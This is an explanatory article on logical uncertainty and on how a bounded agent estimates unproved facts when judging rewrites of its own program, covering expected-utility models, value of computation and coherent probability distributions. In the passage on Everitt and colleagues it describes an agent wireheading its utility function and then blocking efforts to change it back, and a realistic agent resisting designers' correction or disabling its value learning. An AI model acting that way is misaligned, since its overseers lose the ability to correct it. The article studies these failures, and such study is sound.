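# How a bounded agent can estimate logical facts it has not computed, and use the estimates to judge changes to itself

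## The calculation a self-modifying agent has to make

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. A bounded agent has limited time and memory to decide what to do, as every person and computer does. Some agents could also edit the program that chooses their actions. A rewrite is a change that an agent proposes to its own program, and its successor is the agent that exists after the next step, whether or not the rewrite went ahead. To judge a rewrite, the agent needs to know how the new program would behave. It has the code, so in one sense it already has all the information, but it may not know what the code will do. Researchers in logic, decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) have tried to work out how such an agent should estimate what it has not computed, and when it should act on the estimate.

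### Two ways of not knowing

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box with one chute going in and two coming out. A ball goes in, a complicated contraption moves it around, and it drops out of one of the two exits. Someone who doesn't know which contraption is in the box can't tell where the ball will come out, because they lack information about the world. Someone with the full blueprint has that information but may still not have enough time to trace the ball through the levers and work out the exit.

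A few lines of code can work out the digits of pi as far as the googolth (number 10^100) and print "odd" or "even" according to that digit. A programmer can understand every line, but no computer that anyone could build would finish the run. What the program would print is a logical fact, which is a truth that logic or computation alone settles. Being unsure about a logical fact that one has not worked out is called logical uncertainty, or computational uncertainty by some recent authors. The digit itself is not random. Likewise, *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026), which deals with programs too complex to survey in full, holds that there is a fact about how such a program behaves and that probability comes in only because of the reasoner's limits.

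Ordinary probability theory can't represent this, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows every consequence of what it believes. (*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem, as it arises in the logic of knowledge, to a 1962 book by Hintikka.) The theory starts from a set of possible worlds, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. If the googolth digit is in fact odd, it is odd in every possible world, so "the digit is odd" gets probability 1 and "the digit is even" gets 0. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, has the same problem. It requires P(e|h), the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, an article on a forum about reasoning and AI, points out that nobody can evaluate P(e|h) without knowing what h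 implies. If h is the full text of a deterministic program and e is a claim about its output, P(e|h) is 0 or 1, and finding out which takes a computation.

An agent that assigns 0.5 to each parity of the googolth digit can go wrong if it then reasons as usual, as the LessWrong article that the example comes from shows. One of the two parities is false, and in classical logic anything follows from a falsehood, including that the agent will receive a billion dollars. A bet on the digit therefore looks as if it is worth at least $500 million. It also follows that the agent will lose a billion dollars, so the bet has no definite value. An agent that gives some falsehoods positive probability needs rules about which consequences it may draw from them, and the standard theory has no such rules because it never needed them.

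Assuming logical omniscience does little harm when the reasoner is much bigger than the problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. He always knows what a given game will do when he presses a button, though he may be unsure which game he is playing. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than the environment, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as the environment, so she can change herself and has to reason about those changes.

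### The expected utility of a rewrite

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent takes that option. The usual advice is to take the argmax, the option with the highest expected utility.

In most formal models the agent stands outside the world it acts on. It sends actions in and gets observations back, and nothing that happens can touch its program. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally rational learner, works this way, and no computer could run it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the agent inside instead: the environment stores the agent's program, can alter it, and does the computing for it. They define the best program to start with as

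$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

π_t is the agent's whole state at step t, code and memory together, and π_{<t} is the sequence of states before it. The term ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) is the probability that the environment produces π_t next, given that history. The utility u assigns the history so far a number between 0 and 1, and the weights γ_t shrink over time so that the total stays finite. Π is the set of all possible agents. The version with the superscript contains only those short enough for programmers to install, and this limit applies only to the first step. The formula has no symbol for an action, because the agent acts only by being a pattern in the environment that influences the next state. Orseau and Ring also allow the later states π_t to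 include the entire environment, so utility can depend on much more than the agent.

They had programmers in mind, deciding what to install. But a self-improving agent that is deciding what its next version should be has the same problem, as Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, observe. Write h for the history up to now, π for the present program carried forward unchanged, and π′ for the rewritten one. On Orseau and Ring's definition the rewrite is worth

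$$\Delta = \big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(h\pi') + V(h\pi')\big] - \big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(h\pi) + V(h\pi)\big],$$

and the agent should accept it if Δ is positive.

Those letters hide a good deal of computation. Start with V(hπ′). Its value depends on what the new program will output, and the notation buries that output inside ρ, since the environment is what runs the program. Fallenstein and Soares bring it to the surface. In their simplified model, an agent that has observed o and takes the rewriting action a can expect

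$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'\big(o', \pi'(o')\big),$$

where o′ is whatever the successor observes next, P′(o′) is the probability of that observation, and EU′ is the expected utility from then on. (The term with the asterisk covers the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the agent no longer takes in observations and acts on them.) The part to look at is π′(o′), what the new program does on seeing o′. That is a logical fact, and there is one for every possible observation.

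ρ also accounts for the program's speed. Some earlier models gave the agent a fixed number of computing steps per turn. Orseau and Ring drop this limit because the environment in their model determines how much computing the agent does. A program that finds excellent answers too late leads to a worse sequence of states than one that finds them on time. The number of steps a program needs on a given input is also a logical fact, and it is often no easier to find than the answer.

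The other term in the subtraction, V(hπ), is the value of making no change. It depends on what the current program π would do in situations that have not come up yet. The agent is already running π, but it has not computed those future outputs, so both terms contain unknown outputs.

The agent's ignorance of ρ is partly about the world and partly logical. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", by which they mean the universe we live in. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that Orseau and Ring's framework includes no way of computing ρ, because it makes no assumption about how the agent observes its environment. One of Orseau and Ring's examples separates the two kinds of ignorance. The agent is a square of cells in the Game of Life, a grid in which every cell switches on or off by a simple fixed rule. Utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern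 in the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and moving patterns from outside may destroy it. Not knowing what lies outside the square is ignorance about the world. If the state of every cell is specified, the rule determines whether the heart survives, so each ρ is 0 or 1 and any remaining doubt is purely logical.

The agent cannot remove that doubt by computing everything, either. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formally models an agent that its environment simulates, and in this model the environment's capacity always exceeds the agent's. An agent inside the world also changes the world by calculating, so when it works out the consequences of its own actions, the calculation is partly about itself. Orseau and Ring recognize this problem and avoid it by ranking the programs from outside and picking the best, however that program handles self-reference. This is reasonable for a definition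 of intelligence, but it is little help to an agent inside the world that has to decide about π′ now.

### Whose goals, and whose choices

Even an agent that could compute every term would have to decide how to score a future in which it has changed. A rewrite can alter the agent's goals as well as its methods, and a successor with easier goals may give its own results a high score.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three ways of doing the scoring. Each action in their model has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy or the utility function it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make (in this model, for every history of actions and observations). The agent picks the action with the highest value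 Q, and the three definitions of Q differ in only two places:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here h′ is the history after the world responds, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the V in each line is the same kind of value as the Q in that line.

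A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. It therefore does best by adopting one that always returns 1, which earns the maximum possible value, 1/(1−γ), whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command setting its utility to a constant 1. After that it has no reason to play good chess and only needs to prevent anyone from changing its utility function back.

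An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep making the choices, even after it modifies itself. Changes to its own program therefore don't affect the values it calculates, so it is indifferent to such changes and may wreck itself by accident.

Only the realistic agent gets both parts right. It judges by its present utility function, u_t, and expects the successor's policy, π_{t+1}, to choose later actions. A chess program of this kind would predict that a successor content with any position would lose games, so it would leave its utility function unchanged.

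The proof that realistic agents are safe starts with a successor that would, after some possible observation, act worse than the original policy by the original utility function. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, so choosing that successor has strictly lower expected utility than keeping the original policy, and an agent that maximises expected utility won't choose it. Any successor it does choose must also act optimally, so the same argument applies at the next step. The agent may still rewrite itself, such as into faster code, but only in ways that don't lower expected utility by its original utility function. Hibbard had earlier proved that some optimal policy does not modify itself, but a safety guarantee should cover all optimal policies, as Everitt and colleagues' result does.

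But "safe" means safe for the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn better values over time, it may turn off the learning.

A bounded agent has a more basic difficulty with the superscript on V. To evaluate a future under π_{t+1}, it has to know what π_{t+1} will do after every observation. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the effects of its self-modifications, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that the guarantee no longer holds for agents with flaws such as an inaccurate model of the environment or an occasional failure to pick the best action, and that self-modification can make such agents' performance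 deteriorate exponentially.

### Successors that cannot be predicted

Under the Vingean principle, an agent must judge its successor without predicting the successor's particular choices. The principle follows from an observation that Soares and Fallenstein use to explain why, in the cases that matter most, the agent cannot test the new program on every input it might meet. If a parent could check in advance what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already have all the successor's answers, and the successor would not be any smarter. They credit the observation to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who named it in 2013 after Vernor Vinge, a writer who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of agents smarter than they are.

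People can already judge a program without knowing exactly what it will do. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing which moves it would make, but they understood how it searched through possible continuations of the game. That gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and would be effective at it.

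The principle still allows an agent to predict some of its successor's choices. If a rewrite only speeds up a sorting routine, the parent knows that the lists will still come out sorted. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) state the principle as a condition on theories. A theory of how an agent comes to trust its successor must allow for the possibility that the agent can't predict what the successor will do. They find one of their own theorems unsatisfying by this standard. It shows that, under a mild assumption, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its entire policy, a response to every possible observation, in one calculation. They object that nobody could feasibly build a powerful agent that way, since a real one has to do new thinking when a situation comes up.

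In an abstract published as MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares say that the standard framework of expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the principle. Their sum above shows why: it has a term π′(o′) for every observation o′, and the agent is supposed to fill in all of them. In place of the missing outputs, the agent could use a belief about the new code as a whole, such as that it never returns a worse answer than the old code, or that it always finishes in time. Such a statement is itself a logical fact that the agent may be unable to prove, but the agent can try to assign a probability to this one fact instead of working out an enormous list of outputs.

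### A rewrite that depends on one unproved fact

Suppose an agent is considering a faster replacement for its planning routine. Let F be the statement that, on every input up to a certain size, the new routine returns a plan at least as good as the old one's. There are far too many inputs to check. If F is true, the rewrite gains the agent 10 units of utility compared with keeping its present program, thanks to the extra speed. If F is false, the bad plans outweigh the speed and the agent loses 15. It has looked at the code, tried some cases, and puts P(F) at 0.7. The expected value of the rewrite is

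$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-15) = 7 - 4.5 = 2.5.$$

Keeping the present program scores 0, so the agent should accept the change. The break-even probability p satisfies 10p = 15(1 − p), so p = 0.6.

The example makes the agent's problem easier by assuming that it knows what its present program would have done. The numbers 10 and −15 already account for this, so the decision depends only on F. Even so, the margin is small. If the agent had put P(F) at 0.55, the expected value would have been −1.25 and it should have refused the change.

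So a lot depends on whether 0.7 is a good estimate, and it is not obvious what would make it one. F is true in every possible world or false in every one, so a logically omniscient agent would value the rewrite at either 10 or −15, never at 2.5. The bounded agent could wait for a proof of F or spend time trying to settle it. If it acts before F is settled, it needs some account of why 0.7 is a better estimate than 0.55, when the ordinary rules of probability allow only 0 or 1.

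## Deciding whether to compute a fact or estimate it

An agent that puts P(F) at 0.7 can accept the rewrite, refuse it, or first try to find out whether F is true. The third option has an expected benefit, but it takes time the agent could use for something else.

The statistician L. J. Savage pointed out in 1967 that the theory of expected utility makes no allowance for the cost of thinking. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could include this cost without paradox, and *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) took up the question for economists.

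I. J. Good, another statistician, called these two standards type I and type II rationality. Type I rationality is maximising expected utility as if calculation took no time or other resources. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes Good's definition of type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type I agent would already know whether F is true, while a type II agent works it out only if it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by deliberating.

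### What it is worth to settle F

In the example, the rewrite gains 10 if F is true and loses 15 if F is false, and keeping the present program scores 0. Suppose the agent can pay k to learn for certain which it is. With probability 0.7 it will find that F is true and accept. Otherwise it will keep its present program. The expected value is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 - k = 7 - k.$$

Accepting the rewrite at once has an expected value of 2.5, so computing F first is better only if k is less than 4.5. That threshold is 0.3 × 15, the expected loss the agent avoids by being able to refuse a bad rewrite. The value of k has to include everything the agent gives up by checking first, such as the extra speed it would have had during the check.

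If P(F) is some other number p, settling F is worth the smaller of 10p and 15(1 − p), before subtracting anything for the computation used. This value is highest at the break-even point of 0.6, where it is 6. At 0.95 it is 0.75. So when the stakes are the same, the agent should use the most computation to check the rewrites it is nearly indifferent about. If an attempt has an even chance of running out of time, and the agent learns nothing about F from an unfinished attempt, the attempt is worth half of 4.5, or 2.25.

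Most checks that an agent can afford are wrong some of the time. Take one that gives the right verdict with probability 0.9, whether F is true or false. A pass raises P(F) to about 0.95, and a fail lowers it to about 0.21, so the agent should do what the check recommends. That gives

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 15 = 6.3 - 0.45 = 5.85,$$

which is 3.35 more than accepting at once. The most the agent should pay has dropped from 4.5 to 3.35. For a check with accuracy a, the value of following it is 11.5a − 4.5, and this equals 2.5 when a is about 0.609. A check less accurate than that (but better than a coin toss) is worth nothing on its own, because P(F) stays above 0.6 even after a fail and the agent would accept the rewrite anyway.

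The direction of the errors matters too. Failing a good routine one time in ten lowers the agent's expected value by 0.7, and passing a bad one equally often lowers it by 0.45. A search for counterexamples can't fail a good routine, since any input on which the new routine does worse proves F false. Even a search with a one-in-five chance of exposing a bad routine is worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 15 = 0.9.

### Russell and Wefald's formula

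The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the general rule around 1990. They defined the value of a computation, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. In the notation of Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, let s be the results the agent has so far and μ_i(s) the expected utility of option i given those results. If each computation costs c, the value of computation e is

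$$\mathrm{VOC}(e,s) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] - c - \max_i \mu_i(s).$$

Here s′ is the set of results after e has finished, and V*(s′) is the value the agent can expect from there if it makes the best choice at every later step, including when to stop. Stopping has value 0, so when no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the option that looks best.

V* is hard to compute because it covers every sequence of computations the agent might go on to perform. Russell and Wefald's approximation assumes the agent will act immediately after e. It replaces V*(s′) with max_i μ_i(s′), the value of the option that will then look best. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy and point out that it tends to stop computing too early, because changing the agent's mind often takes more than one computation.

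In the rewrite example, suppose the only available test is right 60 per cent of the time, each run reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, and different runs err independently. One fail lowers P(F) from 0.7 to about 0.61, which is still above 0.6, so a single test can't change the decision. The myopic agent therefore values the test at −0.1 and accepts the rewrite untested. But two fails in a row lower P(F) to about 0.51, so the agent should then refuse. Suppose it tests once, tests again only after a fail, and refuses only after two fails. This plan raises the expected value from 2.5 to 3.0 before the tests are subtracted. They take away 0.146 on average, since the agent needs the second test 46 per cent of the time.

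Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy would keep computing, the optimal policy would too, so the myopic policy can err only by stopping too early. If the myopic policy would stop now and in every state the agent could reach by computing further, stopping is optimal. They also proved that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For the rewrite, that is 4.5/0.1, or 45 tests.

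The limit applies only to the average. In one of their examples, an option succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the agent simulates it to find out which. The evidence depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. If simulations take little enough compute, the agent should continue while that difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the difference can keep returning to 0. The agent will stop eventually, but there is no upper bound on how many simulations it might run first.

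A better approximation, called the blinkered policy, considers any number of further computations as long as they are all about the same option. In an experiment with 25 options, it did much better than the myopic policy, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. If the agent had only the 60 per cent test, the blinkered policy would be exactly optimal for deciding on the rewrite, because every run of the test is about the new program and the value of keeping the old one is fixed.

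### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

Working out the value of a check itself takes computing. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that the resources an agent uses to reason about its reasoning are no longer available for solving the problem. Judging whether that was a good use of resources would take more computing, which the agent could also judge, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. So a type II agent that takes its standard literally may never get to the rewrite.

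Lipman's version of the regress starts with a choice between $100 and f(1) dollars, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. Someone who can't see the answer could also try computing f(1) or approximating it. They may not know how hard those computations are, but they could try to find out, for example by buying a book of algorithms without knowing whether it will help. Each time the economist adds options for resolving an uncertainty to the model, those options bring new uncertainty.

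Lipman asked whether this process ever reaches a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about that set. Repeating the step once for each whole number is generally not enough, because a procedure that uses one computation from every level belongs to none of the levels. But Lipman proved that the process does reach such a set if it continues past the whole numbers into the infinite ordinals and no single computation can draw on too many levels at once. The agent then takes whichever option it perceives as best.

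This shows that an economist can consistently assume that a limited agent chooses optimally. It is less useful to the agent, because the proof doesn't construct the set. The proof also takes the agent's perceptions as given, so it gives no reason to perceive P(F) as 0.7. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

A more practical approach is to follow a fixed rule without evaluating it each time. Herbert Simon's "satisficing" agents think until they find an option that meets a preset standard. For rewrites, an agent might spend up to 1 unit searching for counterexamples and accept the rewrite if it finds none. Designers can also have a program learn the rule in advance. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018), the conference version of the 2017 work, presents an algorithm for this because selecting computations optimally is intractable. The algorithm estimates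 the value of a computation using the myopic value of information as a lower bound and the value of perfect information as an upper bound, and learns from experience where to place the estimate between them.

### The best program for the machine

A fixed rule stops the regress, but some fixed rules are much worse than others. Russell and Subramanian therefore changed what the agent's designer should optimise. For a machine M that can run the programs in a set L_M, a bounded-optimal agent runs

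$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in the environments **E**. Slow programs score badly, as they do in Orseau and Ring's model. No program on a personal computer plays perfect chess under tournament rules, but a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results. So some program always meets this standard, which isn't true of type I rationality.

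The best program need not contain the best method for any one decision. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three routines. One takes 2 seconds and returns an answer of quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the agent knows the deadline is 8 seconds away, it should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent has to use the best answer it has by then, the slowest routine has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing, so its expected score is 0.21. Running the 2-second routine and then the 5-second one has an expected score of 0.25. If each second instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, the agent should run the single routine with the highest score after that reduction.

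They also found a way for the agent to do fairly well without knowing the deadline. The agent runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds, and so on. When time runs out, it uses the best answer it has. On a machine four times as fast, this sequence does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadlines. The agent still needs some signal to stop, such as the deadline arriving or its answer reaching a target quality.

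Bounded optimality moves the hard calculation from the agent to its designer. This is a good answer to the regress for most machines, because the designer can spend months on a program that then has milliseconds to act. But an agent considering a rewrite is in the designer's position. It has to compare V for the old and new programs and decide how long to spend on the comparison. For that decision it has to rely on whatever rule its present program already contains, which may not be a good one.

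### Maximising without calculating

Some philosophers reply that nobody ever had to do the calculation. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, argues that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose but leaves open how the agent arrives at them. Someone can catch a ball by moving so that its angle to them stays within a certain range, without working out where it will land. Habits and settled plans can also lead reliably to good choices with very little thought. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) replies to the regress in a similar way. A program's value is how well it performs minus a penalty for the resources it uses, and an observer can apply this standard even if the agent never considers it. In some situations, the observer will find that the agent should not have deliberated at all.

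The lecture notes go further and ask readers to show that calculating is generally a mistake. An agent can go left, go right, or first calculate which has the higher expected utility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the outcomes: going left after calculating leads to the same things as going left directly, except that the agent has also paid for the calculation. Therefore

$$EU(\text{calculate}) = \max\{EU(\text{left}),\, EU(\text{right})\} - \text{cost},$$

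and one of the direct options is always better.

This is consistent with the rewrite example, in which checking first could be worth up to 4.5, because this calculation only adds up probabilities the agent already has, whereas settling F changes them. The notes give an example of a problem this reading leaves unsolved. Someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You could say "181 and 457", and it follows from facts you know that saying this would win the money. The principle recommends saying it however you arrive at those words, but you still don't know that they are the words to say.

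### Choosing a program without knowing what it will do

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, built a decision theory in which the agent can be uncertain about such things. The agent chooses a Turing machine M, which is a formal model of a program, and the expected utility of the choice is

$$EU(M) = \sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\, t,\, O(M,s,t),\, C(M,s,t)\big).$$

Here t is the input and s is a state of the world. O is what the agent thinks M will output in that state, and C is a measure of complexity, such as running time. Because u depends on C, an agent can prefer a faster machine even if the output is the same, as *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) notes about the related framework for games. Such an agent would therefore have a reason to accept a rewrite that only speeds up its code.

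In the main example, the agent has to report whether a number below 2^40 is prime. It gains 10 for a right answer and 1 for passing, and loses 10 if its machine takes more than 2^20 steps. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the agent probably can't do much better than 1. Learning which machine always answers correctly in time would raise its expected utility to 10, so the information is worth close to 9. Like F, this information is a fact about how good a program is.

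Halpern and Pass can also assign a value to information that only makes a computation easier. Suppose a secret number is locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the probability of any secret number, so the usual calculation gives those digits no value. But they cut the number of combinations to try from 2^40 to 2^20, which may make it feasible to open the safe.

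The results depend on whether the agent chooses its machine before or after it learns which number to test for primality. Once it knows the number, it could choose a machine that immediately prints "prime" or one that immediately prints "not prime". One of them is correct, and both take almost no computation. Computing time therefore drops out of the formula, and the whole difficulty is picking the right machine. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes one solution, in which the agent chooses before it sees the number. This fits an agent that rewrites itself, since it adopts the new program before it knows what inputs will come.

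To represent doubt about whether a prime number is prime, the model has to include states in which it isn't. Philosophers call these impossible worlds. Lipman does the same with f(1), treating a fully specified function as random from the agent's point of view. The program that computes it is deterministic, so the probabilities describe only the agent's ignorance, as with the digit of pi.

 

The objection still matters in practice. Running a deterministic test again on the same input gives the same result, whereas tossing a coin again gives a new one. The two-fail plan for the rewrite worked only because the runs' errors were independent. An agent that ran one fixed test twice and counted the result as two pieces of evidence would reject good rewrites needlessly.

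Halpern and Pass also assume that the agent can assign a probability to a statement such as "M will halt in 10,000 steps", without specifying how. They acknowledge that working out such probabilities takes computation too. Logical induction is one way to do it, using a simulated betting market. The model also doesn't require the probabilities of related facts to be consistent. Once impossible states are allowed, an agent could give 0.7 to F and 0.7 to the statement that the new routine does worse on some input within the size limit, although exactly one of the two is true.

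## Assigning probabilities that respect logic

A bookmaker can exploit an agent that assigns probability 0.7 to F and 0.7 to its denial. Suppose the agent treats its probability for a statement as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The bookmaker sells it both tickets for 1.4. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses 0.4 whether or not F is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such bets around 1930 to defend the rules of probability, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's probabilities break those rules.

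### What the bookmaker has to know

Some mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the agent assigns P(A) = 0.8, P(A implies B) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.6, where "A implies B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. The bookmaker sells the agent tickets on A and on "A implies B" for a total of 1.7, and buys a ticket on B from it for 0.6. The agent is now down 1.1, and its final balance depends on which tickets pay.

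| A | A implies B | B | Tickets pay the agent | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | −0.1 |
| true | false | false | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | −0.1 |
| false | true | true | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | −1.1 |
| false | true | false | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | −0.1 |
| true | true | false | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 | +0.9 |

The last row is logically impossible, so the agent always loses at least 0.1. To avoid this loss, it has to raise P(B). If two statements have probabilities x and y, both are true with probability at least x + y − 1, a bound that Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, trace to Boole and Fréchet. Here, A and "A implies B" are both true with probability at least 0.7, and B is true whenever they are, so P(B) must be at least 0.7. P(B) also can't exceed 0.9, because "A implies B" is true whenever B is. Consistency therefore only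 restricts P(B) to the range from 0.7 to 0.9.

Only a bookmaker who has made the inference can set up these bets. The inference here takes a single step, but the argument also applies to a theorem with a million-page proof. If F is true and the bookmaker has proved it, he can buy the agent's ticket on F for 0.7 and make a certain profit of 0.3. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks. Someone who has already seen a coin land can also win bets on it, but nobody calls the loser irrational, because the coin could have landed the other way. If F is true, however, it could not have been false, so any price below 1 is irrational by the standard argument.

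### Rules for a reasoner who hasn't noticed

I. J. Good saw in 1950 that the rules of probability require logical omniscience, and proposed a weaker kind of consistency for limited reasoners. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, took up Savage's complaint about the remote digit of pi. Hacking suggested applying each rule only when the agent knows that it applies. A logical truth must get probability 1 when the agent knows it is one, and the probability that either of two statements is true must equal the sum of their probabilities when the agent knows that they exclude each other.

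An agent that hasn't noticed the inference still counts the last row of the betting table as possible. As far as it knows, the bets could gain it 0.9, so they don't guarantee a loss. Some philosophers have recently built a norm called Personal Probabilism on this idea, which judges an agent's probabilities only across the worlds the agent has not ruled out. They still allow criticism of the agent's ignorance, using Good's work on the value of information. An agent could be criticised this way if it accepted the rewrite without checking F when it could have settled F for much less than 4.5.

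This seems right as an account of when to blame someone, but it gives little help with choosing a probability. An agent that knows of no proof either way may assign F a probability of 0.7, 0.55 or 0.01 without breaking Hacking's rules.

Daniel Garber assigned probabilities to logical facts to explain how evidence that scientists already had could support a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and they counted the explanation as strong evidence for the theory. But if an agent is already certain of the evidence e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h|e) = P(h), so e can't support any new hypothesis h. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), calls this the problem of "new explanation of common knowledge". Garber answered that the support came from learning a logical fact, that h implies e. He treated "h implies e" as a separate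 sentence with its own probability, and required only that an agent certain of both h and that sentence also be certain of e. The agent can therefore be unsure what its theories imply, but it must still know every logical truth that follows from how sentences combine with "and", "or" and "not", and working these out can take a great deal of computing.

In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed requiring the agent to be consistent only over a limited set of sentences, which it can enlarge as it thinks. This suits a bounded agent better, because it can't check every sentence. But the agent still has to be just as consistent within the set, and the choice of set affects what it may believe.

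### Coherent distributions

Gaifman had also worked out, forty years earlier, what complete consistency would involve. Take a formal theory T that can describe computer programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A coherent distribution assigns every sentence in T's language a probability that obeys all the logical relations between them. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define it by two rules, where ⊢ means "proves":

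$$P(\phi) = 1 \ \text{ if } T \vdash \phi, \qquad P(\phi \lor \psi) = P(\phi) + P(\psi) \ \text{ if } T \vdash \neg(\phi \land \psi).$$

The other rules of probability follow, including that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1 and that a sentence is never more probable than one it implies. Gaifman proved that every coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of the completions of T, meaning the consistent ways to answer every question T leaves open. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the completions in which it is true.

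Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds such a distribution by drawing sentences at random from a simple grammar. The process discards any sentence that contradicts those it has kept, and it never stops. A sentence's probability is the chance that it eventually appears among the kept sentences. In a version that Jeremy Hahn describes, the chance of drawing a sentence of length *n* is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, which favours short axioms.

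Suppose T proves only that A and B are not both true, and the grammar produces A, B, "not A" and "not B" with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. A comes first with probability 0.3. If "not B" comes first, A comes before "not A" with probability 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If B or "not A" comes first, A is ruled out. So P(A) = 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, and P(B) is the same by symmetry. The probability that one of the two is true is 0.84, the sum of P(A) and P(B), as coherence requires.

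The general proof is similar. A theorem is consistent with every sentence already kept, so the process eventually draws it and keeps it. The process never keeps a contradiction. If "A or B" is in the sequence, the process can't keep both negations, so it eventually keeps A or B.

No program can carry out this process exactly, because no general method can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates it by searching for contradictions for a limited time, backing up when one is found, and repeating with a longer limit. The fraction of samples that contain a given sentence converges to that sentence's probability.

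### Learning a general law from its instances

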